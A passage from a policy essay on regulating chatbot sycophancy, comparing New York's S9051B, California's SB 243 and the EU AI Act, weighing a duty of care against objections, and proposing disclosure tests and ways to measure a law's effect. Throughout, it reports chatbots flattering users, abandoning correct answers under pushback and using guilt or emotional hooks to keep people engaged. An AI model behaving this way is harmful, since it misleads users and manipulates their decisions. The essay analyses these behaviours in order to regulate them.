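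It is less clear how the ban applies to unintended flattery, which is what OpenAI says the April update produced. The word "purposefully" seems to exclude it. However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines recognise that a model can learn manipulative techniques from human feedback, so a company can't assume that a training accident is a complete defence.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to the models behind chatbots. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to show compliance with legal duties that apply whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess.

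The code describes manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This description leaves out ordinary flattery, as does the threshold in Google DeepMind's safety framework.

| | New York's S9051B | California's SB 243 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover flattery? | Yes, unless the company has established that the user is an adult | No | Only as part of manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
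| Does it cover engagement tactics? | Emotional appeals, and tactics that override guardrails | Only through break reminders for minors | Only if they meet the same test |
| Who can enforce it? | The state's attorney general | People injured by a violation | National and EU authorities |
| What can a company still do to adults? | Flatter them and appeal to their emotions after an age check | Flatter them, make them feel guilty and arouse their curiosity | Use everyday flattery and hooks that do slow or minor harm |

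These laws therefore give little protection against flattery to adults who ask a chatbot about a marriage, a business plan or a political argument. In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht warns that legislators drawn to stories about children may settle for narrow fixes such as age gates. Turning 18 doesn't make people much better at noticing when a chatbot is just agreeing with them, and most participants in the studies of sycophancy were adults.

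### The case for a duty of care

A general duty could cover tactics that legislators fail to list. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that Congress should make chatbot companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for child safety, and publish the results.

The campaign group gives three main reasons. Companies can quietly abandon a voluntary promise when it no longer suits their business. They also have strong incentives to increase engagement, as the leaked Meta guidelines on unprompted messages suggest. Even if the largest companies keep their promises, teenagers may move to apps with fewer safeguards.

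The group also claims that companies have followed only half of their White House commitments, though the scores behind that figure measure only what companies disclosed.

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution when:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

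Suppose a sycophancy test costs $1 million, and without it a company has a 5% chance of releasing a model that does $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so skipping the test is careless. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Suppose the test finds a problem, and choosing the more honest model would cost the company $10 million in lost usage. Releasing the flattering model would be careless if it would do $100 million of harm, but under the formula it seems excusable if the harm would be only $8 million. A court would have to decide whether lost profits from flattery count as a legitimate cost of being honest. If they do, a duty of care will be weakest for the mild, popular flattery that competition rewards most.

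A statutory duty of care would probably have been useful in April 2025. OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong with HH, and its staff had argued about emotional dependence years earlier, so the company would have had trouble claiming that the harm was unforeseeable. But the Raines are already suing for negligence under existing law. A statute would mainly make it certain that the duty exists and require companies to produce evidence before anyone gets hurt.

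Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that OpenAI could probably have caught the failures that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens under such a law. That depends on how good the required tests are, because short tests could miss the same failures.

### Objections to broad rules

Ambrose, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), opposes duties of care and bans on sycophancy, though she accepts that some chatbot rules are necessary, particularly for conversations about suicide.

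#### Are the terms too vague?

Ambrose argues that a vague duty to prevent harm would invite expensive lawsuits, and that companies might respond by blocking useful conversations about eating disorders, sexuality or mental health. She also thinks "sycophancy" is too broad a term to regulate, since one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another sycophantic.

Experts disagree about borderline cases of sycophancy, but much less about typical ones. In Ye and colleagues' survey, they clearly rated abandoning a correct answer under pushback as sycophantic, but were nearly neutral about deferential language. A law could require companies to test whether their models abandon correct answers, and leave politeness unregulated. New York's law does neither, so Ambrose's objection applies fully until the attorney general or a court defines flattery.

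Her other arguments about sycophancy are weaker. She cites the *Science* experiments as proof that people prefer sycophantic chatbots, and concludes that removing flattery would remove what many users came for. But the advice people preferred in those experiments also made them less willing to make amends.

Ambrose also cites Anthropic's finding that 9% of its chatbot's answers are sycophantic. That figure covers only requests for personal guidance, but it supports her point that a law shouldn't treat every chatbot as equally sycophantic.

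#### Does the law restrict free speech?

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to regulate speech. Ambrose expects challenges to content restrictions, bans for minors and time limits, because all of them reduce what people can read or say online. New York's ban on chatbots expressing personal opinions looks especially open to challenge, since it applies even when a user asks for the chatbot's view.

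Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Florida case against Character.AI declined at that stage to hold that they do, and the settlement ended the case before a higher court could rule. Users may also have a right to receive the replies. Rules that require testing are probably easier to defend in court than rules that ban certain sentences, though companies can also challenge a law that forces them to publish something.

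#### Do age checks harm privacy?

Any law that protects only minors needs a way to identify them. Ambrose warns that checking identity documents exposes adults' personal information and excludes people who have no such documents. OpenAI instead estimates age from signals such as the times of day someone uses ChatGPT, and lets adults it mistakes for minors correct the error with a selfie.

Ambrose cites Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces, for a success rate of 99.3% among 13- to 17-year-olds. Yoti counts an estimate as correct if it puts the teenager under 25. At that rate, the software would still judge 7,000 of every million teenagers to be 25 or older. A company using this threshold would also have to ask many 22-year-olds for more proof of age.

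She proposes that parents switch on a "child flag" when they set up a device, and that apps be required to check it. This would require no identity documents, but it wouldn't protect children whose parents don't use it. A rule that protected everyone from manipulation would avoid the problem, because companies wouldn't need to know anyone's age.

#### Will states' laws conflict?

By August 2026, American states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills. Ambrose fears that a patchwork of state laws will complicate compliance without protecting children. Different rules do raise costs, especially for small companies, but they don't necessarily conflict. A company can give minors California's break reminders and also follow New York's ban on flattery.

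Both sides want Congress to pass a national law, which would reduce the patchwork of state laws. In June 2026, the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, which includes the kind of duty of care that Ambrose opposes. Even a weak national law would end the patchwork if it overrode stronger state laws, but users in the stricter states would lose protections.

#### Will users move to less careful apps?

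Both sides also worry that users will move elsewhere. Ambrose notes that children often get around bans, and Character.AI's users complained loudly about its restrictions. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the same risk as a reason for a law, because a voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it.

A law applies to careful and careless companies alike, which narrows the gap between their apps. New York's law covers companies outside the state if they have users there. But regulators will struggle to reach a small foreign app, and the law doesn't stop people from running an open model on their own computer. Open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba did badly in Huang and colleagues' test, so people who switch may end up with a worse chatbot. Even so, many users will probably stay with their current app, and the law will have helped them.

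### Less restrictive rules

Legislators can also regulate a chatbot's settings rather than what it says. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a setting that lets a chatbot give information but not express emotions or form bonds. Ambrose would let parents restrict sycophantic language. She also mentions a Colorado law against giving users points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. Such rewards are much easier to define than flattery. Brookings describes a "duty of loyalty" that targets sycophancy directly and would stop companies from creating emotional dependence.

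Another option is to let companies design their chatbots freely but require them to publish the results. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* recommends regular child-safety disclosures and accounts that parents can monitor. If the disclosure requirement also covered adults, it would need no age checks, and a company could keep a flattering chatbot if it was willing to say publicly that the chatbot flatters users.

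The difficulty is that a company can choose a test it will pass. A useful disclosure rule would have to specify:

- a shared set of test conversations, some of them secret and some of them long,
- tests of the actual app, with memory on,
- separate scores for false agreement, unwarranted praise and attempts to prevent people from leaving,
- and results for the rejected versions that users preferred, as well as for the released one.

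The last item would show whether a company had chosen usage over honesty. Companies would object that publishing it exposes trade secrets, so they might report it confidentially to a regulator instead.

Independent auditors could check the rest. The December 2025 letter from attorneys general asked for such audits, and the EU's code already commits signatories to outside evaluation of their most powerful models, with some exceptions. Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract may be lenient, so a regulator could assign them or pay them from a levy on the industry. Mandatory reporting would also let researchers judge chatbot companies' promises the way King and Lenox judged the chemical industry's.

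### How to measure whether a law works

The audits of ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots weren't designed to measure the effect of a law. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey spans the date when California's SB 243 took effect and shows no trend, but that is almost no evidence about the law's effect, because SB 243 doesn't restrict flattery and covers apps that the survey didn't test.

New York offers a better chance to measure a law's effect. Researchers could send the same messages from teenagers' accounts in New York and New Jersey, before and after 1 January 2027. If flattery fell further in New York, the law would probably be the reason. They could also test accounts of adults who haven't proved their age, since the law should change the chatbot for them too.

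This comparison would miss the law's effect if companies changed their chatbots for the whole country, which they may find simpler, because flattery would fall equally in both states. Researchers would then have to look for a sudden change in January, or compare companies that operate in New York with those that block users there. Either method needs measurements from before the law takes effect, and only a few weeks remain to collect them.
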